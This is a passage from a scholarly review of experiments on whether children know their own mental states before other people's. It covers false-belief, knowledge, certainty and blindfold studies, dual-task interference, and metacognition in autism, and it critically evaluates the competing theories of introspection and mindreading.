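The usual procedure also makes the question about the self easier, because the child has normally said "sweets" aloud before the box is opened. She can answer correctly by remembering her words, whether or not she remembers or understands her belief. Williams and Happé (2009), in *'What did I say?' versus 'What did I think?'*, designed a task in which the child could not do this. The experimenter pretended to have cut his finger and asked the child to fetch him a plaster. The child opened a plasters box, one of three containers within reach, and found birthday-cake candles. Her choice of box showed that she had believed it contained plasters, though she had never said so.

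Williams and Happé gave this task and the ordinary Smarties task to 41 typically developing children with an average age of about four and a half. Later, 26 children correctly reported their own false belief when they had said what they expected, compared with 18 when they had only acted on it. In each task, 23 children correctly predicted what their teacher would think. Nine children answered the question about themselves correctly only when they had spoken, and one only when they hadn't, so the benefit of speaking was unlikely to be due to chance.

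That benefit may have arisen because the children repeated their earlier answer without thinking about belief at all, or because saying the word fixed the belief in their memory. The results of Mitchell and Lacohée's 1991 experiment can be explained in the same two ways. After saying what they thought was in the tube, children chose a picture of Smarties and put it in a postbox. They then did better on the question about their own earlier belief than children who had posted nothing. The picture may have reminded them of what they had thought, or only of what they had picked.

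On either reading, the equal scores in the meta-analysis become harder to interpret. The question about herself is harder because the child has to remember a belief she has since rejected, but easier because she has usually put that belief into words, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. This possibility still doesn't support the self-first accounts, because when the typically developing children hadn't put their belief into words, they did somewhat worse on their own beliefs than on their teacher's (18 correct against 23), although the difference was not significant.

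Of 52 autistic children who did the plasters task, 27 were right about their own false belief and 36 about their teacher's, a significant difference. Williams and Happé suggest that some autistic children solve such problems with rules they have learned about behaviour, and that these rules are easier to learn from watching other people than from watching oneself.

### The other rows of the table

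False belief is the best-studied row of Gopnik and Meltzoff's table, and Nichols and Stich argue that the other rows give the theory-theory little further support. They accept that children's reports about themselves and about others are parallel for sources of belief. In those experiments, children found out what was in a drawer by seeing it, being told or working it out from a clue, and an adult then asked how they knew. Three-year-olds often said they had seen an object when someone had told them about it, and they made the same kind of mistake about other people. But Nichols and Stich predict this parallel just as Gopnik does, because knowing where a belief came from requires reasoning about its causes, not just detecting the belief.

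They don't accept the parallel for desire, because the tasks were too different. To test children's knowledge of their own desires, Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter went to a day-care centre just before snack time and asked children whether they were hungry. After the hungry ones had eaten their fill, the researchers asked them whether they had been hungry before the snack. Between 30% and 40% of three-year-olds said they hadn't. For other people's desires, Gopnik and Meltzoff relied on a study by John Flavell and colleagues, in which a character called Ellie tasted a biscuit and made a disgusted face. Children were asked whether Ellie thought the biscuit was yummy. That question is about her opinion of the biscuit, and the children could see her reaction.

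Similar error rates on such different questions could easily be a coincidence. Nichols and Stich propose a closer match, in which a child who has just eaten until she is full watches another child start eating a snack and says whether he is hungry. The original question also had the same weakness as the sweet-box task, because it asked about a desire the child no longer had.

Perception is one of the easier mental states for children to report. If a card has a rabbit on one side and a turtle on the other, children of two and a half can say which animal the person opposite sees, and by three they can also report what they themselves saw earlier. The theory-theory predicts that children will learn to report their own and other people's perceptions at the same time, but it doesn't explain why they do so this early. Nichols and Stich think the mechanisms for detecting one's own perceptions are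 innate, which would explain why children know their own perceptions early but not why they understand other people's early. These findings therefore don't favor either side much. A clear case of children succeeding with their own states first would be stronger evidence. Nichols and Stich cite one from 1988, in which Wimmer and colleagues found that three-year-olds were better at saying whether they themselves knew what was in a box than whether another child did.

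### One concept, two possible routes

Even if children began to report their own and other people's false beliefs at exactly the same age, this would not establish that people know their own beliefs by interpretation. Carruthers conceded in 2009 that the two-channel account predicts the same thing. Even with a private channel to her own beliefs, a child can't judge "I thought there were sweets in the box" until she understands that people can believe things that aren't true. If she comes to understand this at four, she will start to answer questions about her own and other people's false beliefs correctly at four, although the private channel may have been working before then.

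The parallel is therefore evidence that children apply the same concept of belief to themselves and to others. That counts against any theory on which they have a working concept of their own false beliefs well before they can apply it to other people. But it does not show how a child finds out what she believes. Carruthers later listed the joint development of self-knowledge and mindreading among his theory's main predictions, but some believers in introspection predict it too.

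### What the questions measure

All of this assumes that children begin to understand false beliefs when they begin to answer questions about them. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) call the standard tests elicited-response tasks, because the child has to answer a direct question about what someone believes. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon instead measured how long 15-month-old infants looked at a scene. An actor put a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box while she couldn't see it. Infants looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon inferred that the infants had expected her to act on her false belief.

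If infants understand false beliefs, children of four have only become better at answering questions about them. The parallel between self and other might then come from demands that both questions share, such as holding back the answer "pencils". But several attempts to repeat the infant findings have failed, and in 2018 the journal *Cognitive Development* devoted a special issue to replication studies. The meta-analysis also gives some reason for doubt. Children did better when researchers made the task easier, for example by removing the hidden object so that there was no true location to point to. Yet the youngest children rose only to the level of guessing, and one would expect them to do better than that if they already understood false beliefs and the task had only kept them from showing it.

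Looking studies would be of limited use here even if they replicated reliably. An infant's gaze may show what she expects an actor to do, but it is hard to think of a similar measure of what she thinks she used to believe. Sobel mentions Victoria Southgate's proposal that infants register other people's perspectives before they have a clear sense of self. If Southgate is right, the infant findings do not support the view that self-knowledge comes first.

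In *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues raise the opposite doubt, that children can pass these tests years before they understand belief. On their account, a child of four or five knows that seeing leads to knowing, but not that people keep what they know as a memory or a belief when the situation changes. She reasons that Nicky hasn't looked inside the box, so he doesn't know what is in it and will get it wrong. Since the only choices are sweets and pencils, she predicts that he will say "sweets". Saxe had interpreted the results of Ruffman's bead experiment in terms of a similar rule.

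A child who relies on this rule should make mistakes about true beliefs. Suppose a boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard, goes out to play and comes back, and nobody has touched it. He can't see the chocolate through the cupboard door, so a child using the rule will conclude that he doesn't know where it is and will look in the wrong place. Fabricius and colleagues found published evidence that children fail several kinds of true-belief task. In their own studies, which included 580 children aged four to seven, children found true beliefs no easier than false ones. When asked to justify correct answers about a person with a false belief, they didn't mention the belief.

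A child might also fail a true-belief task because she is puzzled that an adult would ask where someone will look for a thing nobody has moved. Fabricius and colleagues say that their findings need replication and further tests of other explanations. If they are right, though, the parallel between self and other is much less interesting, because a child could apply the rule to herself, reasoning that she hadn't looked in the box, so she didn't know what was in it and must have got it wrong. She would then give matching answers about Nicky and herself without thinking about what either of them believed.

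Children's everyday talk is some evidence that they understand more than this. Wellman and colleagues report that between the ages of three and four, children start to make remarks such as "I thought this was a crocodile, but it's an alligator". A child who says this reports a false belief of her own that she has only just given up, and no adult has offered her a choice of answers. She can't have worked out that she had a false belief by reasoning that she hadn't looked, since she may have been looking at the animal the whole time.

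## Evidence that children know their own states first

Children start to report their own past false beliefs at about the same age as they report other people's, but they seem to report their own knowledge earlier than other people's. In the 1988 experiment that Nichols and Stich cite, Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner let some children look into a closed box, then asked each child whether she knew what was in it. They also asked whether another child, who either had or hadn't looked, knew. These questions have an advantage over the sweet-box task because they concern what the child knows now, not a belief she has given up.

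*The Role of Introspection in Children's Developing Theory of Mind* (Gonzales, 2015) compares the results with those of three later studies. A child had to answer correctly about both knowing and not knowing to be counted as right.

| Study | Average age | Right about self | Right about other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner (1988) | 3 years 7 months | 50% | 13% |
| Wimmer, Hogrefe and Perner (1988) | 4 years 6 months | 94% | 56% |
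| Ruffman and Olson (1989) | 3 years 6 months | 87% | 39% |
| Pillow (1989) | 3 years 5 months | 69% | 56% |
| Pillow (1989) | 4 years 6 months | 69% | 75% |
| Pratt and Bryant (1990) | 3 years 8 months | 81% | 75% |

Pratt and Bryant thought the wording of the question caused the original difference. Wimmer and colleagues had asked a long question that ended "or do you not know that?", and when Pratt and Bryant tried it, most children interrupted halfway through. But Ruffman and Olson asked a short question and still found a large difference. Gonzales suspects another flaw. In all four studies, exactly one of the two children had looked, so a child who could tell whether she knew could answer correctly about the other child by saying the opposite. Pillow's scoring rewarded this shortcut, and children may even have learned it from Pratt and Bryant's warm-up questions about who had which coloured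 tokens.

Gonzales removed the shortcut by asking about self and other in separate tasks. In one, the child looked into one of two boxes, found a key, and said whether she knew what was in each box. In the other, she watched a doll look into one of two boxes and never saw inside either. Among 66 children aged three to six, he estimated that half could pass at about 39 months when asked about themselves and 46 months when asked about the doll. A further 43 children showed a similar difference. *Introspection Plays an Early Role in Children's Explicit Theory of Mind Development* (Gonzales, Fabricius and Kupfer, 2018) then reported that 236 children passed seven months earlier when asked about themselves, both for knowing and for seeing.

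The children in that larger study could report what they themselves saw ten months before they could report what they themselves knew. For both seeing and knowing, they could report their own state seven months before they could report another person's. They could therefore report what someone else saw about three months before they could report what they themselves knew, so children don't learn about their own minds as a whole before they start learning about other people's.

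It is less clear that this lead comes from introspection. When Gonzales asked children whether they knew what was in the box, some answered "a key", and he counted this as right if they also said they didn't know what was in the other box. These children seem to have been thinking about the box instead of their own minds, much as in Gordon's ascent routine. They couldn't answer this way for the doll, because they never found out what it was supposed to have seen. They also had to pretend that a doll can see and know things.

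Gonzales also found a mistake that is hard to reconcile with good access to one's own knowledge. He asked children to guess which of two boxes held a penny. On one trial both boxes did and on another neither did, so every child guessed right once and wrong once. He then asked whether they had known where the penny was when they chose. Two-thirds of three-year-olds and 42% of four-year-olds said they had known when they guessed right but not when they guessed wrong. Most children said the same about a doll that guessed. They apparently judged both themselves and the doll by the rule that people who get something right must have known it. But the question was about what they had known earlier, and they had seen inside the box by the time they answered.

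### Pretence and point of view

Nichols and Stich think children also understand their own pretences before other people's. Gopnik and Slaughter asked three-year-olds to pretend that an empty glass held orange juice and then that it held hot chocolate, and nearly all could say what they had pretended first. Rosen and colleagues showed children a television scene in which the characters sat on a bench and pretended to be on an aeroplane. When asked what the characters were thinking about, 90% of three-year-olds chose the bench rather than the aeroplane.

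Nichols and Stich admit that the two tasks don't match exactly, and the mismatch favours their conclusion. An adult had told the children in Gopnik and Slaughter's study what to pretend, so they only had to remember the instruction. The children watching television saw a bench and had to work out what the people on screen were pretending.

The other example is a drawing of a turtle that seems to be on its feet from one side of a table and on its back from the other. In a 1974 study, between 33% and 50% of three-year-olds could say how the person opposite saw it. Gopnik and Slaughter had children swap seats with the experimenter and then asked how the turtle had looked to them before the swap. To the researchers' surprise, 75% were right. But these children had seen the turtle that way themselves a minute earlier. A fairer comparison would let children sit in both seats before asking them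 what the other person sees.

The turtle task is also a problem for Nichols and Stich, who explain children's mistakes about their own past false beliefs by saying that a wrong answer from the child's theory of mind overrides a weak memory of the belief. A three-year-old's theory of mind should also give the wrong answer about the turtle, since she tends to assume that everyone sees what she sees. Yet she usually answers correctly from memory. Nichols and Stich need to explain why a child can remember how a turtle looked but not what she thought was in a box.

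### Certainty and false belief in the same children

Gonzales observed that only a study that followed individual children could show whether understanding one's own knowledge leads to understanding other people's. In *Thinking about thinking*, Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2025) did this with 52 children in Dundee, testing them three times, about six months apart, starting when they were three or four.

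To measure metacognition, the researchers showed each child two heavily blurred pictures and asked her to point to one of them, such as the duck. She then pointed to one of two drawings of a child's face to show whether she was "sure" or "not so sure". There were ten trials, and nobody told her whether she was right. They also measured inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a ready response. In one game, the child had to obey a nice knight and ignore a mean dragon.

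The mindreading tests had equal numbers of questions about the child and about someone else. The best-matched pair of questions used a drawing on two transparent sheets, which together showed a mouse without a tail. The child drew the tail, and the experimenter then lifted the top sheet, which made the tail look like the string of a balloon. The child had to say whether she had thought she was drawing a tail or a balloon string. On other trials the experimenter did the drawing, and the child answered the same question about the experimenter.

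In the first wave, 80% of the children passed the certainty task, 52% passed the inhibitory control tests and 19% passed the mindreading tests. As a group, they first did better than chance on certainty at an average age of 3.9 years, on inhibitory control at 4.4 and on mindreading at 4.9. Only 6% passed mindreading before certainty. Certainty scores and inhibitory control both predicted how much mindreading improved, but a further analysis suggested that certainty contributed only through inhibitory control.

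Symeonidou and colleagues infer that children first learn to reflect on their own current thoughts, and can extend this to other people once they are able to set aside their own view. This is a modest form of simulation theory. On this account, children need introspection to learn what a thought is, but they don't have to introspect every time they work out what someone else is thinking.

On the questions about past mental states, however, children did no better when asked about themselves than about others in any wave. By the end, 27% had passed the questions about others first, 19% those about themselves first, and 33% both in the same wave. So most children who passed the certainty task before they were four still couldn't reliably report their own false beliefs a few months later. Symeonidou and colleagues accept that someone who cared mainly about this more complex kind of self-knowledge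 could argue that a single system handles self and other.

The study's support for the self-first view depends on the tests being equally hard, and they clearly weren't. The mindreading tests were designed to range from easy to difficult. In the easiest, the child heard where Teddy thought a cat was hiding and had to say where Teddy would look and where she herself would look. In the first wave, 67% answered both questions correctly, not far short of the 80% who passed the certainty task. The researchers didn't ask the child whether another person was sure, which would have been the closest comparison.

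The scoring made the certainty task even easier. According to Symeonidou and colleagues, a child's score was the proportion of her "sure" answers that were right minus the proportion that were wrong, and any score above zero was a pass. The children found the right picture about seven times in ten, so a child who always said "sure" would typically score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and pass without considering how certain she was. Even if confidence tasks measure metacognition, the 80% pass rate is weak evidence that these children could monitor their own certainty.

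The correlations are also weak evidence, because there were so few children and their certainty scores barely correlated from one wave to the next. First-wave certainty scores correlated with mindreading a year later, at 0.38 for questions about others and 0.28 for questions about the child, though the lower figure was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Second-wave certainty scores had almost no correlation with mindreading six months later. In the opposite direction, first-wave answers about the child's own mental states correlated with certainty a year later at 0.36, but answers about other people hardly did (0.05).

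### Studies that point the other way

According to Symeonidou and colleagues, most of the earlier longitudinal evidence suggests that understanding others leads to a deeper understanding of oneself. Three studies found that mindreading at age four predicts what children later understand about memory, such as that a longer list is harder to remember or that prompts help. Another, by Serena Lecce and colleagues, found that mindreading at age five predicts how well children understand their own learning at eight.

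These findings concern a different skill from the one in the Dundee result, although they seem to show the reverse. A child can know that long lists are hard to remember without knowing anything about her own current state of mind. This is general knowledge about minds, which Nichols and Stich also expect her to apply both to herself and to other people. So the findings support the view that people understand their own minds partly through a theory, but they don't show how a child detects what she is thinking.

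Studies of certainty have given less consistent results. Feurer and colleagues found that children's certainty monitoring at six predicted their mindreading at seven. Kloo and colleagues linked early perspective-taking to later metacognition, but they measured metacognition only at the end, so they couldn't test for the reverse effect. Kälin and Roebers found that inhibitory control at five or six predicted certainty monitoring a year later, whereas in the Dundee analysis certainty leads to inhibitory control.

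Culture may also matter. In *How do we start learning to ‘read’ other people’s minds?*, Ross and Doherty (2025) describe giving the same tasks to children in Scotland and Japan. Metacognition and self-control were related in both countries, but neither was strongly related to mindreading among the Japanese children. Ross and Doherty suggest that children whose upbringing puts more emphasis on other people's perspectives may need less self-reflection to consider other people's thoughts. If the finding holds up, introspection may be one way of learning that people have thoughts, but not a necessary one.

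### What infants learn from a blindfold

Other experiments change what a child has experienced and then test what she expects of someone else. Twelve-month-olds usually look where a blindfolded adult turns her head, as if the adult could see. In *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) had some infants of this age wear an opaque blindfold. Others handled it without having their view blocked, or wore one with a window in it. When a blindfolded adult then turned towards an object, the infants who had been unable to see were less likely than the others to look the same way.

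By 18 months, infants normally understand that a blindfold blocks sight. Meltzoff and Brooks gave some 18-month-olds a trick blindfold that looked opaque but was easy to see through. The University of Washington reported that only these infants followed the gaze of a blindfolded adult. Brooks explained that these infants assumed the adult could see through the blindfold too.

Senju, Southgate and colleagues (2011), in *Do 18-Month-Olds Really Attribute Mental States to Others?*, used the trick blindfold to study false belief. Infants first wore either the trick blindfold or an opaque one that looked identical. They then watched a puppet hide an object. An actor put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the object away. Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked towards where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be, while those who had worn the trick one did not. None of the infants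 had previously watched anyone wearing these blindfolds, so they couldn't have learned how people in them behave.

In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a similar result with great apes. Some apes learned at close range that a barrier was opaque, while others learned that they could see through a barrier that looked the same from a distance. Later they watched someone move an object while another person was behind the barrier. The apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to look where that person would falsely believe the object to be.

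Both studies inferred what their subjects believed from where they looked in anticipation. This method comes from a 2007 study. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* notes that the study reported data from only 20 infants. The experiments on gaze-following are more reliable evidence, since several attempts to repeat infant false-belief findings have failed.

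These experiments show that infants use their own experience to understand other people, as a simulation theorist would expect, though an infant may have learned only a fact about the cloth. Even if she did notice that she couldn't see, she would be aware only of her own perception, which Carruthers accepts that people can introspect. The experiments are therefore a bigger problem for the view that children learn about minds only by watching others than for the view that people know their own beliefs through interpretation.

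*Shifting goals* describes an experiment in which ten-month-olds learned to use a cane to pull a toy within reach. Afterwards, they seemed to understand that someone else reaching for a cane wanted the toy, but infants who had only watched the cane being used did not. Learning to use the cane helped them understand another person's goal, though they may never have attributed a goal to themselves.

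### Other people's perspectives first

Victoria Southgate, who also worked on the trick-blindfold study, has proposed almost the opposite of a self-first account. Older children and adults often let their own knowledge bias their judgments of what others know, but Southgate suggests that young infants have an altercentric bias, meaning that they give priority to what other people are attending to. In her proposal, infants don't yet recognize any perspective as their own, so nothing competes with the other person's. Once a sense of self develops, the two perspectives conflict, and children do badly on false-belief questions until they can hold back their own view. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* cites the proposal in support of its account of how self-knowledge develops.

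In 2023, Velisar Manea and colleagues tested whether another person's perspective affects what infants remember. Eight-month-olds, but not twelve-month-olds, expected an object to be where another person had seen it, even when they themselves had seen it somewhere else. In 2022, Yeung and colleagues studied 18-month-olds, some of whom could recognize themselves in a mirror. The infants who recognized themselves showed more conflict, measured by pupil widening, when their own view of a scene differed from someone else's. Southgate would predict both results.

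It is less certain that infants with this bias are reading minds. *Vicarious representation* discusses an experiment in which eight-month-olds showed the same brain response when an object was hidden from another person as when it was hidden from themselves. The paper argues that infants can represent where an object is in relation to someone else without attributing a belief to that person. An infant who confuses what she saw with what someone else saw has also failed to separate the two minds, so it would be odd to say she understands the other person's mind.

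Evidence from adults is mixed at best. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* tested whether an onlooker's false belief affects adults who must use their own experience of a blindfold to work out what she can see, and found no effect. Earlier reports of altercentric bias in adults may therefore have reflected where people direct their attention, though this task may also have been too demanding for the bias to appear.

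### How the theories can explain these results

Gopnik's theory-theory has the most trouble explaining the seven-month lead, because children who apply one theory to everybody should succeed with themselves and others at the same time. Carruthers can say that the child has more evidence about herself. She can picture the key or hear its name in her head, while all she knows about the doll is that it looked. She could also tell from her hesitation that she is unsure about a blurred picture. Lyons and Ghetti, who designed the original certainty task, even trained children to think about how quickly they had guessed.

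This explanation makes Carruthers's theory harder to test. If he can always say that children know their own states first because they have better evidence about them, then finding that they do can't count against his prediction that the two abilities develop together. An experimenter could make the evidence more equal, for example by letting a child watch someone else hesitate over the blurred pictures and asking whether that person is sure. Carruthers would struggle to explain the result if children who could judge their own certainty from similar cues regularly failed this test.

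Nichols and Stich expect children to detect their own states early, so their account fits the finding that children know their own states before other people's, but it fits the timing less well. They think the monitoring mechanism is working by age two and a half, but Gonzales estimated that at 39 months only half of children can say whether they know what is in a box. Nichols and Stich could reply that younger children have the mechanism but don't yet understand the word "know". This is plausible, but it means that the mechanism alone doesn't give a child knowledge she can report.

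Children's lead in knowing their own states and the blindfold experiments both support Goldman's view, but the lucky guesses are a problem for it. A child who imagined being the doll and choosing a box at random should realize that she wouldn't have known where the object was. Most children said that the doll had known, so they were probably using a rule that links success to knowledge, and Goldman has to treat this as one of the cases in which people don't simulate.

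Southgate's theory can explain why infants seem to do well on tests that three-year-olds fail. It would also predict that self-reflection interferes with mindreading for a time. But among children tested in Dundee, wherever certainty monitoring and mindreading were related, those who did better on one also did better on the other.

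## Autism, dual tasks and animals as tests of a shared mechanism

Researchers can't tell whether self-knowledge and mindreading depend on the same mechanism just from the ages at which they appear. They have therefore looked for people and animals that have one ability without the other. They have also tried to disrupt people's knowledge of their own minds by making them read someone else's at the same time. Carruthers expects the two abilities to fail together, while Goldman, like Nichols and Stich, thinks mindreading can fail on its own.

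### How to score confidence

In most of these experiments, people make a simple choice and then say how confident they are in it. The scoring matters, because in the Dundee study a child who always said "sure" would typically have passed. Many researchers now use the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′ ("d-prime"). It measures metacognitive efficiency, or how well a person's confidence tracks her accuracy given how good she is at the task.

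A person's d′ measures how well she can tell the options apart, allowing for any habit of favouring one answer. It is zero if she is guessing. Her meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. If her confidence reflects all the information behind her choices, meta-d′ equals d′, and the ratio of the two, called the M-ratio, is 1.

Suppose Anna has a d′ of 2, so about 84% of her answers are right if she has no bias towards either option. Her meta-d′ is 1, so her M-ratio is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. Ben has a d′ of 1 (about 69% right) and a meta-d′ of 0.9, so his M-ratio is 0.9. Anna's confidence is a slightly better guide to whether she is right, but Ben makes much better use of the information he has. Someone who is equally confident about every answer has a meta-d′ of zero, however accurate the answers are.

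Dividing by d′ makes the measure unstable when people find the task hard. A d′ of 0.1 and a meta-d′ of 0.5 give an M-ratio of 5, and a few such scores can distort a group's average. The M-ratio also doesn't quite measure self-knowledge. A man who is sure of every answer without good reason, and says so, reports his state of mind perfectly but scores zero.

### Confidence, gambling and a second task

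Nicholson, Carruthers and colleagues used the M-ratio in three experiments. In the first, 25 autistic and 25 neurotypical (non-autistic) children and adolescents, aged about 13 on average, compared two patches on a screen and chose the one that was lighter or had more pixels. The two groups had similar IQs. The autistic group did much worse at describing films of triangles that seem to deceive each other, which is one test of mindreading. The difference was smaller, and not statistically significant, on a second mindreading test, naming the expression in a photograph of someone's eyes.

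After each choice in the gambling task, participants clicked on a triangle or a circle. The triangle won them 30 points if they had chosen the right patch and lost them 30 if they hadn't, while the circle won or lost 10. The confidence task used the same scoring, but participants answered "yes" or "no" to "Are you confident?" instead of clicking on a shape.

The second experiment tried to make mindreading temporarily harder for 160 neurotypical adults. Each did either the gambling task or the confidence task. Half of them also listened to recorded phrases, such as "That's not what I was told", and chose which of two words, such as "uneasy" or "provoked", described the speaker's state of mind. If judging the speaker's state of mind uses a limited resource that people also need for judging their own confidence, their confidence should become less accurate.

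But any second task might have that effect. In the third experiment, two new groups of 31 adults did the confidence task while judging whether each speaker was male or female. One group heard the original recordings. The other heard actors say the words of each sentence in reverse order and in a neutral voice, which left almost no mental state to detect.

| Average M-ratio | Confidence task | Gambling task |
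|---|---|---|
| Autistic young people | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Neurotypical young people | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Adults, no second task | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Adults, judging the speaker's state of mind | 0.02 | 1.08 |
| Adults, judging the speaker's sex | 1.02 | not tested |
| Adults, judging the speaker's sex, words reversed | 1.73 | not tested |

On the confidence task, the autistic group scored 0.67 standard deviations below the neurotypical group. On the gambling task it scored slightly higher, but not significantly. Judging the speaker's state of mind lowered adults' scores by 0.47 standard deviations on the confidence task and by 0.24 on the gambling task, though the second drop was not significant. Judging the speaker's sex had no significant effect on either task.

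Carruthers predicted this pattern, but the statistics are weaker than they look in the table. His interpretation requires a larger effect on confidence than on gambling, and the p-value for that difference was at the usual threshold in the first experiment (p = 0.05) and just below it in the second (p = 0.03). An effect size of 0.47 with about 40 people in each group would also normally give a p-value of about 0.04, not the 0.01 that Nicholson and colleagues report.

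The average of 0.02 is misleading too. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 4, so the average doesn't show that people who were listening for states of mind had no idea when they were right. Their average meta-d′ was 1.13, compared with 1.76 among people with no second task, while d′ hardly changed. Their confidence therefore became a worse guide to their accuracy, but it was far from useless.

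The third experiment is the least convincing. *The future of metacognition research* calls the control task "similarly demanding", but deciding whether someone sounds uneasy or provoked is surely harder than deciding whether the speaker is a man. The words for feelings also changed on every trial, whereas "male" and "female" stayed the same. Nicholson and colleagues accept that the mindreading task may simply have taken up more attention or working memory. When both groups heard the same recordings, the difference between them was again borderline (p = 0.05). A harder control task that didn't involve minds, such as identifying unfamiliar accents, would be a better test.

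Among people who did the confidence task without a second task, M-ratios correlated only weakly with scores for describing the triangles (0.24 in the first experiment and 0.26 in the second). Both correlations were significant only on one-tailed tests, which count only a correlation in the predicted direction. M-ratios did not correlate significantly with scores on the eyes test. The researchers estimated that they would need about 90 people to detect a correlation of this size reliably, but they had 50 and 40.

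### What the interference rules out

If the dual-task result holds up, it counts against wholly separate mechanisms. A question about a speaker's mood should disrupt a monitoring mechanism unrelated to mindreading no more than an equally hard question about her accent. Nichols and Stich could reply that the second task made people's confidence itself less accurate, not their knowledge of it, since the M-ratio doesn't distinguish between the two. But people also need accurate confidence to gamble well, and the second task hardly affected their gambling.

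Nichols and Stich have a better reply. To answer "Are you confident?", a person has to decide how sure she must be to count as confident, and perhaps consider how likely she is to be right. Nichols and Stich already assign this kind of reasoning about oneself to the theory of mind. They can therefore hold that she detects her state directly and needs her theory of mind only to answer the question. This is close to Carruthers's own view, because he accepts that people have direct access to feelings, perhaps including a feeling of being sure.

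The result fits Goldman's account. He holds that a listener works out how someone feels by simulating that person and introspecting the result, so the listening task would use the same capacity as the confidence question. Nicholson and colleagues accept that this experiment alone is consistent with a self-first account. The model with one mechanism and two modes of access also predicts the result, because the listening task would already be using the shared mechanism.

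A different second task might distinguish Goldman's view from Carruthers's. People can sometimes read minds by applying a general rule, such as that someone who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is in it. If mindreading interferes with confidence judgments only because it involves introspection, a task that people solve by rule shouldn't interfere. Carruthers should expect interference either way, because he thinks applying the rule uses the same faculty.

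### The dispute over autism

Because the dual-task result fits both theories, Nicholson and colleagues rely on evidence from autism to rule out Goldman's. Goldman attributed autistic people's difficulty with mindreading to a difficulty with imagination, which would also explain why many autistic children do little pretend play. He therefore expected autistic people to know their own minds as well as anyone else. Nichols and Stich expected the same, because damage to the theory of mind should leave the monitoring mechanism working.

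Nichols and Stich relied partly on a 1994 study in which Russell Hurlburt and colleagues gave beepers to three adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis on the autism spectrum. They could describe what was in their minds at each beep, which was mostly visual images. But they could also pass at least simple false-belief tests, so they had some ability to read minds. Their reports of images also don't count against Carruthers's view, since he thinks people can introspect images.

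The autistic group's poor confidence scores are evidence against Goldman's prediction, but not against every self-first account. Someone could argue that autism impairs introspection, which in turn impairs mindreading. Nicholson and colleagues know of nobody who has proposed this, but they accept that their experiments don't rule it out.

The same group had already tested 21 autistic and 22 neurotypical adults in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2019). The autistic adults' confidence again tracked their accuracy less closely, by 0.67 standard deviations. Mindreading scores accounted for about 14% of the variation in how closely confidence tracked accuracy. The researchers drew a further argument against Goldman from these data. If autistic people read minds badly because they have trouble simulating,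 their mindreading scores should predict their metacognition less well than other people's do. The researchers found no such difference, although a study of 43 people could easily have missed one.

Williams, Lind and Happé (2009), in *Metacognition may be more impaired than mindreading in autism*, agree with Carruthers in rejecting both separate mechanisms and self-first accounts, but think the evidence from autism favours one mechanism with two modes of access. On that model, autism could weaken both the shared mechanism and the private channel, which would impair self-knowledge in two ways. The autistic children's results in the plasters-box experiment fit this idea, but Carruthers can accept Williams and Happé's own explanation, that the children relied on learned rules about behaviour.

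All of this assumes that autistic people have poorer metacognition, and the evidence is mixed. *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) combined 17 studies of 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic people. Autistic people were less accurate about their own minds by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, but the results varied far more than chance would explain.

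Age accounted for some of the variation. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations in children and 0.27 in adults, and the adult figure was compatible with no difference. The kind of judgement may also matter. Autistic people did worse at judging whether an answer they had just given was right and whether they would recognize a word they couldn't recall. When they had to predict how well they had learned something, the average difference was almost zero, but that average combines one experiment with a large difference in favour of the non-autistic group and another with a large difference in favour of the autistic group.

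Individual studies have had mixed results, which makes it hard to generalize. In *Metacognition, Metamemory, and Mindreading in High-Functioning Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Grainger, Williams and Lind (2014) found that 18 autistic adults were worse than 18 non-autistic adults at judging whether they would recognize a forgotten item. The autistic adults also rated their own metacognitive abilities more highly than the non-autistic adults rated theirs. In *Judgment of Learning Accuracy in High-functioning Adolescents and Adults*, the same researchers (2016) found that autistic people predicted their learning of word pairs as accurately as non-autistic people did. In a study of eyewitness memory, *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism*, both groups were more confident in accurate answers than in inaccurate ones, with no significant difference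 between them.

If autistic adults read other minds badly but know their own normally, this is the dissociation that Goldman, and Nichols and Stich, predicted. Carruthers could answer that some adults have learned to compensate. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, provide some support for this. They asked people to bet up to five counters on each of their answers. Autistic adults bet as accurately as others of the same age and IQ, but took longer to decide. They may have been using a different, more laborious method, or they may only have been careful. To make compensation a serious explanation, researchers would need to identify the method and show that it fails when people have no time to use it.

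Ordin, Barbarroja and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, asked 33 autistic people and 33 matched controls whether two three-dimensional shapes were the same shape seen from different angles. The autistic group made more mistakes but had higher M-ratios, the opposite of a metacognitive deficit. Group membership seemed to explain 70% of the variation in M-ratio, which is implausibly high for a psychological difference of this kind. The statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards an average, and this can make groups look more distinct than they are. When Ordin and colleagues compared confidence in right and wrong answers directly, the gap was about the same in both groups.

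The best evidence of a connection may come from larger samples of the general population. In *Computations of confidence are modulated by mentalizing ability*, van der Plas, Livingston and colleagues (2021) found that better mindreaders had higher metacognitive efficiency among 477 people. In a further study, van der Plas and colleagues found that both abilities were lower in 40 autistic people than in controls matched for age, gender, IQ and education. In *Metacognitive monitoring and the hypercorrection effect in autism and the general population*, Williams, Bergström and Grainger had also found an association between the two abilities among 83 adults who rated their confidence in answers to general knowledge questions.

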